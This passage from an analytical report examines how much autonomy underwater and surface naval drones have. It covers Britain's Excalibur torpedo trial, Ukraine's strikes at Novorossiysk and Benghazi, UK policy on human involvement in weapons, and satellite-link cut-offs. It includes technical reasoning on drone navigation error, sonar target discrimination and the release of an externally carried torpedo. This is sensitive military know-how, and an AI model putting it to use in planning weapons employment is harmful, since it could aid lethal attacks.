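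As of November 2026, the United States had "no major operational program" for large underwater drones, Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor. Jones said American efforts had repeatedly stopped and restarted, but that the situation could change quickly.

### Two vehicles on parade

China displayed two extra-large vehicles, HSU100 and AJX002, at a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. Jones says China has shown vehicles for carrying torpedoes, special forces and supplies, but that outsiders can't tell whether they are operational or "a form of misdirection". Observers at a parade can see a hull's size and shape, but they can't tell how far the vehicle can travel, how noisy it is, what its software can do or whether the hull is empty.

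Other evidence suggests that China is serious about using such vehicles. Satellite images show a large ship under construction in Shanghai that analysts believe will launch and recover underwater drones. A navy has little reason to build such a ship to support a hoax, although it might be for much smaller vehicles than the two in the parade. China is also mapping large parts of the seabed in the western Pacific. The maps have scientific and commercial uses, and would also help a submerged vehicle work out where it is.

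China has not disclosed who would authorise an attack by either vehicle. Foreign navies therefore have to plan without knowing the vehicles' capabilities or what China would allow them to do.

### How much the vehicles can do alone

The companies that build these vehicles describe them as highly independent. Shane Arnott, an Anduril executive, told Defense Daily that Ghost Shark's software would allow "autonomy controlling autonomy", meaning the vehicle could act as a mother ship to other drones. Hammond said in August 2026 that AI lets Ghost Shark "behave much like a crewed submarine".

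Furgolle gave a much more modest account in January 2026. He wrote that people still steer or supervise most underwater drones remotely, and he called fully autonomous military use embryonic.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Furgolle's judgement covers the whole field, including the cable-controlled robots that oil companies and mine-clearance teams use every day. It is not a specific assessment of Ghost Shark, which nobody can steer continuously on a long submerged passage. Anduril, which has a commercial interest in Ghost Shark, is describing what it designed the vehicle to do.

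Hammond's comparison is also narrower than it sounds. His example was that the software gives priority to the safety of mariners, both on the surface and under water. To avoid a ship, a vehicle only needs to detect it and track which way it is moving, but to attack it lawfully, the vehicle must also identify it.

Furgolle divides an underwater drone into separate technologies: navigation, energy, detection, communication and mission autonomy. A fully autonomous vehicle needs all of them, but they are advancing at different speeds. Better AI helps most with planning missions and interpreting sensor data, but it does not increase battery capacity.

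Navigation remains difficult because a submerged vehicle's position errors build up between satellite fixes. Doppler sonar helps by bouncing sound off the seabed to measure speed. With a good system, the error might be 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, or 0.6 to 3 nautical miles over the 600-nautical-mile passage to the strait.

Most Doppler sonars work this way only within a few hundred metres of the bottom. In deeper water they measure speed relative to the water, so they miss any current that carries the vehicle. An undetected current of 0.2 knots would push the vehicle 24 nautical miles off course in five days. If it then laid mines, they would be 24 nautical miles from where the navy thought they were, and any warning to merchant ships would give the wrong location.

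The vehicle can correct its position by comparing the seabed with a stored map, if a good one exists, or by listening to acoustic beacons, if any have been planted. The simplest method is to raise an antenna above the surface for a satellite fix, which also lets the vehicle receive messages. Better underwater navigation therefore removes another reason to raise the antenna, so headquarters may have fewer chances to contact the vehicle.

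Breakdowns are harder to handle without a crew to replace a fuse, tighten a leaking valve or notice that a pump sounds wrong. If mission-ending faults occur at random, once every 60 days on average, a vehicle has about a 63 per cent chance of completing a 28-day patrol. To raise that to 95 per cent, engineers would have to reduce such faults to one every 18 months. Furgolle considers lithium-ion batteries, the obvious power source for many of these vehicles, still not quite reliable enough for military use.

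A navy with dozens of fairly cheap vehicles can accept losing a few. Hammond said in 2025 that he didn't expect the first Ghost Shark to serve for 30 years, as a crewed submarine does (Australian Department of Defence, *Ghost Shark and AUKUS*, 2025). But if an armed vehicle fails, its weapons may end up at an unknown location on the seabed. Partial faults can be worse than complete ones, because a vehicle with a few broken hydrophones may register a quiet, empty sea and carry on.

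### Recognising a ship by its sound

Flakus expected that Orca would almost certainly be worse than a crewed submarine at detecting, tracking and classifying contacts, because it has no experienced submariners on board and its smaller hull limits the size of its sonar.

AI may reduce the first disadvantage, because pattern-recognition software has improved enormously since Flakus wrote in 2022. Training it for this job still requires good recordings of the right ships, which navies collect slowly and guard closely. Furgolle notes that object recognition is less advanced under water than on land or in the air. Human analysts also need years of training, and Flakus estimated that they might take weeks or months to analyse the recordings from one long mission.

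Software can do less to make up for a small sonar. A row of hydrophones can't separate two sounds if the angle between them is smaller than roughly the wavelength divided by the length of the row. At 1 kilohertz the wavelength is 1.5 metres, so a 60-metre row can distinguish ships about 250 metres apart at a distance of 10 kilometres, while a 5-metre row needs them to be about 3 kilometres apart. On the smaller sonar, a landing ship and a fishing boat 2 kilometres apart at that distance could appear as one confusing vessel. The vehicle could tow a longer row, but this would add drag and the row could catch in nets.

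Even a good classifier would make many mistakes in a busy strait. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of enemy landing ships and mistakes only 1 per cent of other ships for one, and that 500 other ships and one landing ship pass in ten days. The classifier would raise about five false alarms, so any report of a landing ship would have only about a 16 per cent chance of being right. A vehicle authorised to fire at the first match would probably sink the wrong ship.

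Officers can set a stricter threshold, but the vehicle will then miss more real targets. They can also limit the permission to the hours when they expect the landing ship, so that fewer other ships can trigger a false alarm. Flakus's proposals for what Orca should do after a detection do not include firing. The vehicle could report at once, record the contact and carry on, or release a buoy that delays its transmission until the vehicle has had time to leave.

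The best check is for the vehicle to come up and look at the ship through a camera on a mast. This exposes the vehicle, though less than a radio transmission would. Once the mast is up, sending the picture to an officer ashore takes a few more seconds.

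## Britain's Excalibur and the torpedo firing of September 2026

A vehicle that must have an officer's approval before it fires needs a link to that officer and a weapon it can launch on command. Britain has tested both on the uncrewed submarine XV Excalibur, in separate trials. In July 2025 operators in Australia controlled it while it was submerged in British waters, and in September 2026 it launched an American torpedo off Scotland.

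### A vessel for building trust

The "XV" in XV Excalibur stands for "experimental vessel". Built by MSubs, a company in Plymouth, Excalibur is 12 metres long and 2 metres wide, and displaces 19 tonnes. A British attack submarine displaces more than 7,000 tonnes. When the Royal Navy named the vessel in May 2025, it planned two years of trials and said that Excalibur would "not perform operational duties". Excalibur is therefore not part of Britain's fighting fleet, even though it has launched a torpedo.

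Accounts differ on when the navy received Excalibur. At the naming ceremony, an admiral spoke of taking ownership that day. According to Barton in *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*, the agency, which buys Britain's submarines, formally handed the vessel over in December 2025. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) gives January 2026, which may only be when the handover was reported.

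Barton writes that the navy wanted Project Cetus, the programme behind Excalibur, to build trust in naval autonomy and to test military payloads and missions. How much trust a trial can justify depends on what the navy is trusting the vehicle to do. If a vehicle completes *n* independent trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Thirty faultless voyages would rule out a failure rate above about 10 per cent, but it would take about 300 to rule out a rate above 1 per cent.

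Two years of trials could produce a useful number of voyages, so the navy may well learn from Excalibur whether such a vessel can find its way home. It is much harder to establish whether a machine can be trusted to pick targets, because the trials also have to cover different ships, weather and background noise. The navy would learn little about how the machine would perform in a crowded strait from three hundred runs past the same target ship on the same range.

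### Fitting the torpedo

The torpedo launch was part of AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. A US Navy office for rapid development approved the work, called Project Broadsword, in February 2026, according to *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026). *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) reports that Excalibur launched a Mk 48 torpedo on 13 September at the British Underwater Test and Evaluation Centre. The range is near Kyle of Lochalsh, on Scotland's north-west coast. The experiment took three weeks, according to Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*.

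*US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Excalibur carried the torpedo underneath its hull. This meant engineers did not have to build a torpedo tube into a small vessel, but it made the release harder to manage because the Mk 48 weighs 1.7 tonnes, according to *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* (Szondy, 2026). A torpedo of its size displaces about 1.3 tonnes of seawater, so a vehicle that releases one suddenly becomes about 400 kilograms lighter in the water. Unless it takes in about 400 litres of water, it will start to rise, which could reveal it just after it has attacked.

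A torpedo carried outside the hull also adds drag. If Excalibur were a plain cylinder, the Mk 48 would increase the surface in contact with the water by about an eighth. By the range formula for large vehicles, that would reduce Excalibur's maximum range by only about 4 per cent.

The vehicle has to hold the torpedo, power it, load its settings and start it at the right moment. Shephard reports that engineers gave Excalibur a specialist management system to "fire and control" the weapon. The navies said the trial proved the mechanical, electrical and software connections between an American weapon and a British vehicle. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said it validated a "shared vision for true interchangeability", meaning that one ally's vehicles could carry another's weapons.

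*Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) called the event a "live firing". The US Navy called the weapon an exercise torpedo, and Rafidiarimanda calls it inert. These descriptions would all fit a real torpedo that ran under its own power without a warhead, which is how navies normally use exercise torpedoes. Nobody has reported how far the torpedo ran.

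Reports also disagree about the torpedo's version. Shephard identifies it as the Mod 4, an older design, while Rafidiarimanda, citing the website Navy Lookout, identifies it as the Mod 7, which has a more modern sonar. The published weight fits the later versions better, but reporters may have taken it from a general fact sheet. The version matters little for judging Excalibur, because a torpedo that homes better doesn't make the vehicle that launches it better at choosing a target.

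According to Ya Libnan's *UK and US make first-ever torpedo test from uncrewed vessel* (2026), Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, said the lethal payload illustrated that uncrewed systems can do more than surveillance. He is right about the payloads such vehicles can carry, but the trial provides much less evidence about their ability to make decisions.

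### Releasing a weapon and deciding to use it

An attack with a torpedo involves a chain of tasks, and accounts of the trial cover only the early ones.

| Task | Reported evidence from the trial |
|---|---|
| Carrying the torpedo under water | Excalibur did this |
| Releasing the torpedo | Excalibur did this, using its new management system |
| Guiding the torpedo after launch | The system was meant to control the weapon, but nobody describes it doing so |
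| Detecting a target | None |
| Identifying the target | None |
| Deciding to attack | None |

The Prime Minister's Office did not say who gave the firing command, what link carried it, or whether the torpedo had a target. Allison, Naval Today and Militarnyi's *USA and the UK Test Launch of the Mk 48* (2026) don't answer these questions either. The navies may have answered them elsewhere, so the omissions don't show that the answers are secret, and they certainly don't show that Excalibur chose anything.

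A person very probably approved the launch, because staff on a torpedo range normally clear the area and give permission for each run. They could have sent the command by cable, by radio or by acoustic modem at short range. Alternatively, engineers could have programmed the time and place of the release before Excalibur dived. The vehicle would then have fired with nobody in contact, but only as one step in a programmed route.

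Once engineers have connected the torpedo to the vehicle's computer, the command to fire can come from an officer ashore, a timer or a program that classifies sounds. A navy could therefore move the vehicle several rungs up the ladder of delegation by changing its software, and a foreign observer could not tell by looking at the hull. This makes Broadsword more important than a simple fitting job. The connection could also help keep people in charge, since a navy could build in an external lock like the one on American ballistic-missile submarines.

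Keeping people involved after the launch is a separate problem. A Mk 48 fired from a crewed submarine unreels a thin wire behind it, which the operators aboard can use to redirect the torpedo or call it off. A run can last ten minutes or more, long enough for someone to notice a mistake. On Excalibur, the wire would connect the torpedo to a computer. Without a live link to people, that computer would have to decide whether to call the torpedo off, and raising a mast to get the link would expose the vehicle just when the enemy was looking for whoever had fired.

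The navies have left much of this to the next phase, Project CUTLASS. Naval Today reports that it will deal with "command and control architectures" and tactical use. CUTLASS will use Anduril's Dive-XL, which doesn't have to surface, so the designers can't rely on regular contact to settle who commands it.

### Control from the other side of the world

The trial with Australia is better evidence about supervision. The Royal Navy (2025) announced on 11 August 2025 that operators at a control centre in Australia had controlled the vessel during Exercise Talisman Sabre in July. Plymouth, where Excalibur is based, is over 10,000 miles away. Army Recognition's *British Navy conducts remote intelligence mission with undersea robot XLUUV Excalibur* describes a real-time intelligence mission, and New Atlas' *Royal Navy robotic sub controlled from 10,000 miles away* places the patrol at the Devonport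 naval base.

The commands must have travelled nearly all of the 10,000 miles by satellite or cable, which takes a second at most. Sound would take about three hours to go that far through the sea, even if it could get there. The last stretch, through the water at Devonport, was harder. The Royal Navy said that Excalibur was submerged but did not say how the commands reached it. The vehicle may have kept an antenna above the surface or towed a float, or a modem on a quay or a nearby boat may have relayed the commands as sound.

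Any of these would have been harmless in Plymouth but risky in an enemy strait. The trial suggests that people can supervise such a vessel from almost anywhere if they accept the exposure. The navy did not say this, but it follows from the physics of radio and sound in seawater.

"Controlled" could also mean several things. If the operators sent Excalibur new destinations and received short reports, an acoustic link of a few hundred bits per second would have been enough. If they steered it turn by turn while watching live sonar images, they would have needed a link thousands of times faster, and almost certainly an antenna or a cable. The first arrangement is closer to how a navy would supervise a vehicle on patrol, but short reports would give an officer little evidence for an order to fire.

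A new trial combining the two reported ones would show how Excalibur behaves when it loses its communications link, which neither of them did. Excalibur would search for a target ship among other vessels, send its evidence to an officer and wait for an answer. On some runs, the range staff would cut the link without warning and check whether the vehicle held its fire. They could do most of this without releasing a torpedo, so several hundred runs would be affordable.

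### What Type 93 may be allowed to do

Type 93 is the large uncrewed submarine that Britain plans to put into service. The navy has presented it as part of a "hybrid" fleet of crewed and uncrewed vessels. It is expected mainly to listen for Russian submarines as part of Atlantic Bastion, a plan for watching the North Atlantic. A vehicle that only listens and reports needs no authority to use force, because a crewed ship or aircraft can make the attack.

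Britain seems not to have decided whether Type 93 will also carry weapons. It was still developing its requirements in late November 2026, according to Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy’s Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?* Dave Allen of Anduril UK told the magazine that the company could adapt Dive-XL to each customer, and that the Australian navy had chosen Ghost Shark's payloads for its own problem. Anduril has an obvious interest in selling Britain a version, but Allen's point also means that a navy could buy the vehicle as a listening post, add torpedoes years later, and only then face the question of who may fire them.

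British policy sets a flexible requirement for human involvement. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. It required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide that involvement by watching in real time or by setting the limits within which the system operates.

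If setting limits counts as involvement, the officers who authorised attacks on landing ships before the 20-day patrol in the strait began could meet the requirement, even though the vehicle would choose which ship to attack and when. The CAPTOR mine might also have met it, since officers chose its position and settings. The words "context-appropriate" leave ministers to decide whether a permission several days old is enough for a busy strait.

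The case for this flexibility is strongest for weapons that have to react quickly. A ship's automatic gun may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so waiting for approval of each shot could get the ship sunk. The crew can still watch the gun and switch it off. An uncrewed submarine following a landing ship may have hours but lacks contact with its operators. A rule written for fast weapons would let a navy give up supervision of the submarine because it is out of contact, even when there is time for a person to decide.

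Whether the ministry's promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons closes this gap depends on what the promise covers. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. Without one, officials can say that a vehicle isn't fully autonomous because a person set its limits. They can also ask industry for a fully autonomous vessel without breaking the promise, because a vessel that sails itself need not choose what to attack. The competition document for the navy's underwater programme asked for such a vessel.

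## Ukraine's strike on a submarine in Novorossiysk and its long-range naval drones

On 15 December 2025, nine months before Excalibur launched its torpedo on a Scottish range, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) announced that an underwater drone called Sub Sea Baby had blown up a Russian submarine in the naval base at Novorossiysk, on the eastern shore of the Black Sea. If the claim is right, this was the first successful attack on a ship by an uncrewed underwater vehicle, according to TWZ's *Ukraine Claims World’s First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025).

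Sub Sea Baby destroys itself when it attacks, unlike a reusable uncrewed submarine such as Ghost Shark. But the strike is a rare chance to check how much autonomy an underwater weapon needs in a real attack.

### What happened at the pier

The target was an Improved Kilo-class submarine, a diesel-electric type that Russia uses to fire Kalibr cruise missiles at Ukraine. The SBU said the strike caused "critical damage" and put the submarine out of action. It also released a video, apparently from a harbour camera, that shows a large explosion at the submarine's stern but not the craft that caused it.

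Russia's defence ministry denied that any ship, submarine or crew in the base was harmed. But it called the event "sabotage", and the Black Sea Fleet acknowledged an attack, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *First ever underwater drone strike on Russian submarine carried out by Ukraine* (2025). Both governments therefore agree that there was an attack on the harbour.

TWZ's *Aftermath Of Ukraine’s Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025) compares a satellite image from 11 December with others taken after the attack, which show a large piece of the pier missing where the explosion took place, just off the submarine's stern. Some observers put the centre of the blast less than 20 metres from the visible end of the hull. Part of a Kilo's stern is under water, so the actual distance to the hull was smaller.

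The damage to the submarine is much less certain. Plunkett and Barton (2025), in *Ukraine claims successful UUV strike on Russian Kilo-class submarine*, report that two of the three submarines moored in that part of the base later moved, while the one nearest the explosion stayed in place. It appeared to sit low at the stern, though TWZ could not confirm this. TWZ also saw no sign of the emergency work that severe damage would normally require, such as containing an oil leak.

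The Russian ministry released a video to show that the submarine was intact, but the video leaves out the stern, the part closest to the blast. It also seems to show broken concrete on the pier. This makes the denial hard to believe in full, but without a view of the stern, the video can't establish whether there was a hole or how large it was.

British Defence Intelligence judged on 20 December that the strike had "likely" caused significant damage and left the submarine unable to sail by itself, according to Pavliuk's *UK intelligence analyses Ukrainian strike on Russian submarine in Novorossiysk*. Britain supports Ukraine and did not publish its evidence for this judgement. Citing open sources, it said the submarine was still in port on 18 December, after other Russian vessels had left the base as a precaution.

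Viktor Kevlyuk, a Ukrainian defence analyst, writes in LB.ua's *Strike on submarine. Black Sea Fleet and Baba Parazka* that the water beside the pier is about 9 metres deep and the submarine draws 6.2 metres. A boat that flooded completely would therefore settle about 2.8 metres and rest on the bottom. That drop should be fairly obvious from above, but observers disagreed about whether the waterline had changed at all, so damage to the propeller, shaft or rudders seems more likely than a sunken submarine. Kevlyuk also estimates a hole about 1.5 metres across, but he assumes a 150-kilogram warhead, and the SBU has not published the warhead's size.

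### An underwater craft or a very low boat

Ukraine says the attacking craft travelled under water. According to LB.ua, posts by Russians on Russian channels instead described a new semi-submersible, which runs on the surface and partly submerges as it nears the target. Neither the harbour video nor the satellite images can show which account is correct. The number of craft is also unclear, because the SBU's announcement used the plural "drones", as Gosselin-Malo (2025) noted in Defense News.

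The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) later offered indirect evidence. Its *New details of unique special operation* reports that the SBU first destroyed an Il-38N patrol aircraft at the Yeysk airbase, supposedly the only Russian aircraft of its type in the Black Sea region that could have detected Sub Sea Baby on its approach. Destroying an anti-submarine aircraft would make sense before an underwater strike. But the same page adds that the aircraft was already working against Ukraine's maritime drones, so the SBU had reason to destroy it whether or not it planned to use an underwater drone.

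The harbour defences also leave it unclear whether the drone was submerged. TWZ credits it with getting past barriers at the entrance, but H I Sutton, a submarine and naval drone analyst, thought the entrance was open at the time, according to NV's *Analyst explains how Ukrainian underwater drone struck Russian Kilo-class submarine* (2025). A low boat could also have got in through an open entrance. Sutton saw no defensive fire, which suggests that the guards never noticed the attacker. That fits a submerged craft better, especially if the attack came in daylight, as TWZ says. British intelligence dates it to the night of 14–15 December, when guards could more easily have missed a low boat.

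An underwater craft is the more likely explanation, because Ukraine had been developing such craft for more than two years and the Russian account is publicly available only second-hand and without pictures.

### Three accounts of the steering

The SBU did not disclose the launch point, the route or the method of control, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Ukrainian Underwater Drone Allegedly Damages Russian Kilo Class Submarine*. Other people have offered explanations that differ greatly in how much autonomy they attribute to the drone.

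| Account | Link the craft would need | What people could do near the end | What the craft would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact never lost | An antenna or float at the surface, or a relay close by | Correct the course or call off the attack | Perhaps only small corrections |
| Semi-submersible craft | An ordinary radio or satellite antenna | Steer by camera up to the pier | Perhaps nothing |
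| A kind of autonomous torpedo | None after the last programmed point | Nothing | The final track and when to explode |

Kevlyuk writes that the craft travelled from the Ukrainian coast to Novorossiysk "without losing communications at any point", and mostly credits the planners and operators. The route around Crimea from near Odesa is roughly 700 kilometres. Sound alone could not have maintained contact over that distance without a long chain of relays. If Kevlyuk is right, the craft must have kept an antenna or a float above the water for nearly the whole journey.

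His account therefore fits the Russian description of a semi-submersible better than the idea of a craft that stayed submerged throughout. Both descriptions could be partly true. A craft might travel for a day or more just below the surface with a small antenna showing, then dive for the last few kilometres. People could have supervised almost all of that mission but had no contact with the weapon when it exploded.

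Naval News' *Ukraine strikes Russian submarine with 'Sub Sea Baby' drone* suggests that the drone was closer to an autonomous torpedo. Its operators would guide it to the general area through a series of waypoints, and its own systems would then take over. This could explain how it made several turns in the confined waters of the base. The article calls this probable but adds that real-time guidance may still have been possible. Defense News repeated the idea but credited it to Naval News, so both reports rest on the same informed guess.

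The navigation does suggest some help from outside. Even with a good Doppler sonar, a craft that stayed submerged for 700 kilometres could end up 0.7 to 3.5 kilometres off course, which is too inaccurate for entering a harbour. If the craft fixed its position by satellite 5 kilometres from the pier, the error at the pier would be only 5 to 25 metres.

The explosion was within 20 metres of the visible stern. A craft following stored coordinates might come about that close, but one would expect the same of a remotely piloted craft or one using sonar to home on the hull, so the position of the blast does not show which method was used. Homing on noise, as the torpedo in the CAPTOR mine did, seems the least likely method, because a submarine moored with its engines off makes little sound and other vessels lay close by.

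### A target that stays where it is

Whichever account is right, people could have made the most important decision before the craft left, because they knew which base the submarine was in and apparently which pier it was at. On the ladder of delegation, this is an attack on a target a human chose, and the craft provided at most terminal guidance. If the craft only followed stored coordinates and exploded at the last one, the attack belongs on a lower rung, that of the programmed route.

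Orders are also much less likely to go out of date when the target is moored. Even if the craft took three days to arrive, the submarine was still within a few metres of where the planners had last seen it. The craft did not need to find it again among unknown ships or compare its sound with a library of recordings.

The harbour camera made the order even safer. It gave staff ashore evidence from a source other than the vehicle, so the vehicle's poor link mattered less. The released images show ships inside labelled green boxes, which Naval News took as a sign that image-recognition software was helping to identify them. The clearest use of AI in the operation may therefore have been on a computer in Ukraine, where people could check its answers.

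If the submarine had sailed ten minutes before the explosion, staff watching the camera's video could have called off the attack only if they still had contact with the craft. Otherwise, it would have blown up an empty berth or the next submarine along. An attacker may accept that mistake inside a naval base. It would be much less acceptable at one of the commercial berths elsewhere in Novorossiysk, or in a strait where the next vessel might be a fishing boat or a hospital ship.

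One-way underwater drones are also designed for fairly static targets, such as ships in port and maritime infrastructure, which is why they are much slower than torpedoes, according to *Таємниці четвертого виміру* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian weekly Український тиждень. A slow craft can carry more energy for a long journey, but it has little chance of catching a ship that sails away, so software that could choose among moving ships would be of limited use to it.

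Sutton called the route into the harbour "extremely challenging navigation". The craft would have had to pass ships and barges near the entrance and then turn back sharply towards the submarine. Doing this without a human operator would be impressive engineering, but it would show only that the craft could steer itself accurately, not that it could decide which ship to destroy.

### Why Ukraine went under water

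Ukraine's naval drone campaign began with surface craft. It has mainly used two families of explosive boats, military intelligence's agile Magura and the SBU's heavier Sea Baby (Inside Unmanned Systems, *In First Attack By UUV, Ukraine’s ‘Sub Sea Baby’ Drone*). These boats and cruise missiles drove much of the Black Sea Fleet from Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, to Novorossiysk, about 200 miles further east.

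According to *Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*, three to five Magura boats could surround a ship autonomously, but an operator with a laptop-sized console gave the command to explode. This arrangement depends on a live radio or satellite link.

Russia responded with floating barriers across its harbour entrances and around its ships. In 2023 a boom at Sevastopol stopped a Ukrainian naval drone, and Russia later added more elaborate layers. Floating barriers work well against fast boats, which have to break through or jump over them, but much less well against craft that pass underneath, unless the defender also hangs nets below.

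Ukraine was already working on underwater craft by then. It announced one called Toloka in 2023 and showed images of another, Marichka, that September. Marichka is about 6 metres long and 1 metre wide, and its stated range of 620 miles (about 1,000 kilometres) would be more than enough to reach Novorossiysk from Odesa. Its designers have not published how it navigates. Observers guessed that, like the surface boats, it would find ships by itself and wait for a person's command to explode, but under water that command might never arrive.

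Toloka reappeared in September 2025 with claims that it could travel far across the Black Sea, and a heavy version is called the TLK-1000. TWZ found no clear link between either craft and Sub Sea Baby, which, according to Naval News, probably developed from the Sea Baby boat. The three names therefore may not refer to successive models of one design. Secrecy is unusually tight. A Ukrainian industry source told Gosselin-Malo that almost nobody knew of the operation in advance, and the manufacturer of the Sea Baby boat has never publicly identified itself.

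TWZ says that going under water makes the craft harder to detect and destroy, and may let it get around the barriers. Neither reason involves letting a machine decide more. Ukraine already had a working method of remote control, and accepted a worse link for a better chance of reaching the ship. If Sub Sea Baby did steer itself at the end, it did so because of Russia's barriers and because seawater limits communication.

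This suggests how militaries could hand more of an attack over to software without planning to. When a defender blocks surface drones, the attacker switches to underwater ones and needs software for the part of the attack that a pilot used to handle. Russia dispersed its vessels from the base after the strike. If they change berths often, a drone's stored coordinates could soon be out of date, and the attacker would need more recent intelligence, a communications link close to the target, or a drone that can search.

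Ukraine still uses surface boats as well. In September 2026 they hit the Nefrit, a ship linked to the Russian government, at Sochi. The harbour had a floating boom, but the ship was tied up outside it (Sutton, 2026, *OSINT*). A fast boat that people can steer remains the simpler weapon against a target with no barrier in front of it.

### Seven boats at Benghazi

The Russian corvette Merkury had no barrier in front of it either. Early on 22 November 2026, Ukrainian naval drones struck the ship at its berth in the Libyan port of Benghazi, about 1,000 miles from Ukraine. It burned and capsized. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, confirmed that Ukraine was responsible (Höller, 2026, *Ukraine confirms it sank Russian corvette in Libyan port*). That evening, drones struck a Russian cargo ship near the port, according to Schrijver (2026).

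The sinking of the Merkury is much better established than the damage at Novorossiysk because satellite images show the corvette on its side. The reported numbers of boats are also consistent. The SBU said it used seven against the two ships. Libyan officials said that defenders destroyed at least four and that two hit the corvette, which would leave one for the cargo ship. The Maritime Executive's *Massive Attack on Russian Shipping in Benghazi* (2026) likewise reported that up to six boats attacked the corvette.

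The SBU said that a "mothership" had carried the boats to the area, but did not say what kind of vessel it was or where it released them. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Did Ukraine Use A Mothership To Launch Its Sea Drone Attack*, think it more likely than not that Ukraine used one, but warn that it would have good reason to mislead people about this. Libyan officials said the boats had come from a Ukrainian-run base in western Libya. Another claim was that they had come from Albania, whose government firmly denied it.

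*Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified* (Sutton, 2026) examines a photograph of one of the boats, which had apparently broken down, and places them in the family known as Sargan-3000 or Sea Baby-II. These are surface craft, so they could have kept a radio or satellite link all the way to the target.

The SBU's video strongly suggests that the boats had a live video link near the end of their attack. It includes views from the boats' own cameras as they close on their targets. A boat that explodes destroys any recording on board, so it must have transmitted the pictures of its final approach beforehand. Software may have been steering while people watched, but somebody probably had the chance to intervene.

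The attackers may have misidentified a ship even with people watching through cameras. The Maritime Executive wrote that a second cargo ship, reportedly also attacked, was flying the Maltese flag, and that the attackers may have mistaken it for a Russian vessel called the Anastasiia. The SBU's account mentions only one cargo ship, the Angara, which early reports had called the Ascalon. If the report of the Maltese-flagged ship is right, recognising a particular merchant ship was hard even with a video link, and a submerged vehicle would have to do it mostly by sound.

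### Where the long reach came from

The headline figure of 1,000 miles is the real distance to Ukraine, but no credible source claims that the drone boats sailed it. Altman and Rogoway call a launch from Ukraine's own shores nearly impossible. The boats were launched within range of their target, from either a ship or a base in Libya, and the only disagreement is about which. The figure therefore doesn't show that Ukraine's drones can cross a sea and find their targets alone.

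If a mother ship had released the boats 20 nautical miles from Benghazi, they would have reached the harbour in half an hour at 40 knots, and the planners' information would have been half an hour old. From Misrata, where Radio France Internationale had reported a Ukrainian presence, the crossing is around 250 nautical miles, or just over eight hours at 30 knots. Both journeys are far shorter than a 20-day underwater mission without orders.

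A mother ship alone might not have been enough to control the boats. Ordinary short-range radio needs a nearly clear line of sight, which the curve of the Earth blocks at longer distances. With one antenna 20 metres up on a ship and another a metre above the water on a boat, the range is about 12 nautical miles. Beyond that, operators would need a satellite link or an aircraft to relay the signal. The SBU's video includes a view from the air, so an aircraft was probably nearby, though nobody has said it relayed the signal.

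Satellite links are the more familiar method. Russia has fitted Starlink terminals to some of its own drone boats, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Drone Boats Fitted With Illicit Starlink Terminals*. These terminals can carry live video from almost anywhere at sea until somebody jams them or switches off the service. Published accounts of Benghazi don't identify the link used. The available evidence suggests that a ship or base accounted for most of the distance, and that satellite links probably covered the rest. Autonomy doesn't explain the distance, though it may have helped the boats keep formation or approach together.

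How much the attacks at Benghazi and Novorossiysk left to software depended mainly on whether the weapon could keep an antenna above the water near its target. The boats at Benghazi probably stayed in contact with people to the end, even though they struck further from home than the craft at Novorossiysk, which very possibly lost contact for the last few kilometres. This runs against a common assumption that machines need more independence the further they go.

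Ukraine also made up for its boats' visibility by sending several of them. If defenders stopped four of the seven, each boat had about a 43 per cent chance of getting through. If each boat's chance was independent of the others', the chance of at least one getting through was about 98 per cent. A navy that can accept losing several boats may therefore not need to hide them under water or give up the link that lets people supervise them.

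That option becomes less attractive when the defender adds barriers. Within a day, Libyan authorities had lined up about two dozen small boats to block that part of the harbour. Permanent floating barriers were in place by 28 November, according to NV's *Satellite imagery reveals Black Sea-style defenses at Libya’s Benghazi port* (2026). Ukraine had met the same defence in the Black Sea before it sent Sub Sea Baby. Its campaign is now spreading. *Beyond the Black Sea*, from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that five vessels linked to the Russian military were hit in 12 days, from the Gulf of Finland to Libya.

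A mother ship could release underwater drones as well as boats. At 5 knots, a drone released 20 nautical miles from a port would arrive in four hours. It would be out of contact for much of that time, but its orders would be only hours old, and the people who sent it could have checked the berth that morning. For a port on an open sea with plenty of passing traffic, this method would be an alternative to a vehicle that travels for days and chooses its own targets. It would not work for the strait in the 20-day patrol, where the enemy watches both shores and would probably notice a ship waiting 20 miles away.

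## Starlink cut-offs and jamming as a rival route to autonomy

A boat on the surface can use a satellite link, as the Ukrainian boats at Benghazi probably did, but only while the company or government that provides the link allows it. Ukraine and Russia have both steered naval drones through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and both have lost access to it. Armies also jam each other's aerial drones every day. Suppliers and enemies can therefore cut weapons off from their operators, as seawater does, and some of those weapons now choose their own targets.

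### The boats that lost contact near Sevastopol

On the night of 16–17 September 2022, Ukraine sent naval drones against Russian warships in the bay of Sevastopol for the first time. Participants said the Starlink connection dropped abruptly 70 kilometres from the target, according to *UP*, Euromaidan Press' summary of reporting by the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda.

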